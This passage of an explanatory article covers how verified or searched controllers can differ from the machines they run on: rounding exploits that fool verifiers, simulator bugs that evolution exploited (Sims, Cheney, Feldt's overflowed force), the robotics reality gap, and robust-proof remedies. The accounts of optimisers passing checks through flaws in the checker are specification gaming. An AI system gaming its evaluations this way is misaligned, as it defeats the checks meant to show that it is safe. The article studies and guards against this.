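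People built those networks to deceive a verifier. A search that scored candidates on the actual computer would reject the toy controller above, because it visibly fails. But the search could keep a controller that is safe only because of how the computer rounds. A verifier that uses real-number arithmetic would then report a violation that never happens on that machine, and the controller might fail after a move to a different processor.

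### Verifying the code instead of the formula

Another option is to verify the program that runs. Manino and colleagues built a benchmark to test how well existing tools do this. It has 912 C programs, from single functions to whole networks, each with a property known in advance to be true or false. One of the functions, $x/(|x|+1)$, should never fall as $x$ rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it can. The result is 0.9375 at $x = 15$ and 0.93749994 at about 15.000003.

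Eight general-purpose program verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time for each program. On average they were right about 11% of the programs and wrong about 3%, and gave no verdict on the rest. These four returned the most verdicts:

| Tool | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |

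Most of the wrong verdicts were false alarms, which waste time but don't put an unsafe controller into use. PeSCo's ten wrong verdicts, however, were false proofs. Nearly all of the errors that CBMC and Pinaka made on programs that call mathematical functions disappeared when the tools were given the source code of those functions.

The tools did poorly on controllers. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 programs containing networks trained for tasks such as balancing a pole or docking a spacecraft, and the other tools solved none. ESBMC, which the researchers help to develop, solved 231 of the 912 programs in its 2025 version, with ten wrong verdicts, but only 114 in its 2026 version, with none. Real-number verifiers handle far larger networks, so engineers currently have to choose between a proof about the formula and a proof about the code, which is possible only for very small networks.

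They also found evidence that rounding seldom matters for ordinary networks. They translated problems from the neural network verification competition into C and reran the violations that real-number verifiers had found. In 206 of 208 problems, at least one violation also occurred in the C program. They had no similar way to check the proofs of safety.

### Free energy from a simulator

Physics simulators can be wrong by much more than a rounding error. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolution exploiting such errors. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to swim. His simulator used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each short time step.

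A weight on a spring illustrates what goes wrong. If it swings at frequency $\omega$ and each step lasts a time $h$, Euler's method multiplies its energy by

$$1 + h^2\omega^2$$

at every step, although the energy of an ideal spring never changes. Swinging ten times as fast adds a hundred times as much false energy per step. Some of Sims's creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and swam at impossible speeds.

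Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots made of cells. To save computation, their simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, and the lowest cells sank into the ground between time steps. The simulator pushed these cells back up, and the robots used the pushes to vibrate across the floor.

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved a controller for the cable that brings aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. The search found almost perfect solutions suspiciously quickly. These solutions applied so much force that the number became too large to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. A verifier that worked from the simulator's code could have correctly proved that the recorded force never exceeds its limit, even though the controller would have wrecked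 a real aircraft.

These stories don't show how common the problem is. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprises and published the best of the 90 submissions as 32 anecdotes. The exploits were also easy to notice because their results were absurd. An exploit that raised a score by only 5% could easily go unnoticed and remain in the final controller.

### From simulation to robots

The most direct comparison of searched and designed controllers on real machines comes from swarm robotics. In 2014, Gianpiero Francesca and colleagues compared two automatic methods on a swarm of 20 e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots. One method, EvoStick, evolved the weights of a neural network. The other, AutoMoDe-Vanilla, searched for combinations of hand-made modules. The modules were six behaviours, such as "stop" and "move towards the light", and six conditions for switching between them. Both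 methods used the same simulator.

In simulation, the evolved networks outperformed the controllers they were compared with on two tasks, gathering in one place and foraging, but on the robots they did worse. This loss of performance, which engineers call the reality gap, was large enough to reverse the ranking.

The researchers then added human experts and five new tasks. Some experts could write any controller, while others had to use Vanilla's modules. Vanilla again beat EvoStick on the robots, but it didn't beat the human designers. The reality gap also affected the human designs, and restricting the designer to the modules helped both people and the automatic method. In 2015 the same group introduced Chocolate, which searches the same modules with a stronger algorithm. It outperformed both Vanilla and the human designers.

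EvoStick's network had no hidden layer, so complex internal structure can't explain its losses. More searching doesn't explain them either, since Chocolate's stronger search improved performance on the robots. Francesca and colleagues argue that a flexible controller can fit the quirks of its simulator more easily than one made of a few fixed modules. The evidence is limited to one kind of robot and a handful of tasks, and the experts had limited time.

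Antoine Ligot and Mauro Birattari later reproduced the reversal without robots by designing controllers in one simulation model and testing them in another. The second model didn't have to be more complex than the first. A controller can therefore lose performance just because the two models differ, as happens in the toy plant when $g$ changes from 1 to 1.1.

### When the designer's model is wrong

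Human designers make the same kind of mistake, sometimes with worse results. Manino and colleagues mention two well-known numerical errors in conventional software. In one, the first Ariane 5 rocket, worth about $370 million with its cargo, broke up shortly after launch in 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4 and converted a number related to sideways speed into a 16-bit integer. Engineers had left the conversion unprotected because the number couldn't get too large to fit on Ariane 4's flight path, but it did on Ariane 5's.

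In 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery failed to intercept an incoming missile, and 28 soldiers died. The battery counted time in tenths of a second, but one tenth has no exact binary form, so each count was off by about a ten-millionth of a second. After 100 hours the error was about 0.34 seconds, long enough for the missile to travel more than half a kilometre.

A mathematically optimal controller can also fail if its model is wrong. In 1978, John Doyle examined a standard formula for combining an optimal controller with an optimal estimate of the state. He showed that for any error in the actuator's strength, however small, there is a plant on which the resulting design cannot tolerate it. The formula optimises average performance for the given model and, like the search that picked $k = 1.9$, does not account for errors in that model.

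Investigators could trace the Ariane failure to an assumption that someone had justified by citing the rocket's flight path, but Thompson and Layzell never found out exactly what their circuit relied on.

### Allowing for the mismatch in the proof

Engineers can deal with rounding by making the verifier round lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The verifier also has to allow for every rounding error that the running network could make. Jia and Rinard point out that the result then holds only for certain ways of running the network, so the verifier's developers should state which ones.

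They also suggest making the arithmetic exact. If every weight and signal is a multiple of some fixed step, then the possible sums of their products are evenly spaced, a distance $s$ apart. As long as the machine's error is less than $s/2$, rounding to the nearest possible value gives the exact result. The table for the three-bit controller was exact for a similar reason. However, engineers then have to verify a quantized network, and the tools for that are less developed.

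For errors in the plant, engineers can prove the property for a whole family of models. In the toy plant, let

$$x' = x + gu + w, \qquad 0.8 \le g \le 1.2, \quad |w| \le 0.2.$$

With $u = -0.5x$, the size of the next state is at most $0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8$, so the specification holds for every model in the family. With $k = 1.9$, the next state can reach $-1.28x$ even without $w$, so a verifier would reject that controller. The proof holds whatever causes $w$, whether wind, sensor noise, rounding or an effect nobody has thought of, provided that the total stays within 0.2.

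Someone still has to justify the 0.2 bound on $w$, and no proof about the model can do that. Measurements in which $w$ never exceeds the bound support only a statistical claim. A larger bound is safer but rules out more controllers. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, adds a run-time monitor that checks whether each new measurement is consistent with the model. If it isn't, a fallback controller can take over, but by then the system has already departed from the model used in the safety proof.

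### Allowing for it in the search

A search can also score candidates on several versions of the model. If it tests the toy controllers at $g = 0.8$, 1 and 1.2, $k = 1.9$ fails at $g = 1.2$ and loses its perfect score. Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey studied a version of this in 1995 by evolving controllers for a small robot in simulators with no noise, realistic noise and twice the realistic amount. The controllers evolved with realistic noise transferred best to the real robot. With too much noise, evolution could produce controllers that relied on the noise.

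Some searches, such as evolution strategies, randomly vary the controller's weights by default, which puts controllers that work only at one exact setting at a disadvantage. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) reports that walking controllers for a simulated humanoid tolerated changes to their weights much better when they came from evolution strategies than when they came from gradient-based reinforcement learning. In the toy plant, a 10% change in the weight $k$ has the same effect as a 10% change in the actuator strength $g$, because only their product matters. A walking robot has no such simple equivalence, so a controller that tolerates altered weights may still fail on a slippery floor.

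Thompson planned to apply the same idea to hardware by scoring each circuit on about ten chips. These methods protect only against the kinds of variation that people thought to include. They make a proof with a disturbance bound more likely to succeed, but they can't replace it.

### Whether search widens the gap

There is a statistical reason to expect search to widen the gap between simulation and reality. Suppose a candidate's score in the simulator is its true quality plus an error caused by the model, and the two vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 10 candidates will score about 2.2 on average, and half of that is error. The best of 10,000 will score about 5.4, of which 2.7 is error. The winner is a better controller than before, but the gap has more than doubled. If a few errors are enormous, as with Feldt's zero force, one of them may account for the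 winner's whole score.

The pursuit controllers of Jain and colleagues fit this pattern. The six best designs lost the most when the researchers rechecked them with a different thrust model. A person who tunes a design in a simulator introduces the same bias, but usually tries far fewer candidates.

Search tends to widen the gap between the model and the machine when it scores flexible controllers in a single model and the proof uses that same model. The swarm experiments suggest that restricting the parts controllers are built from can outweigh this effect. Scoring on the real machine avoids the simulator's errors but leaves people unsure which model to use for a proof, as with Thompson's circuit.

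The gap between the model and the machine is harder to foresee with undirected search, because the search leaves no list of the assumptions that the controller it selects depends on. Engineers can partly make up for this by keeping a second model out of the search and testing the finalists on it. If a finalist performs much worse on the second model, that suggests it relies on something specific to the first, even if nobody can identify what.
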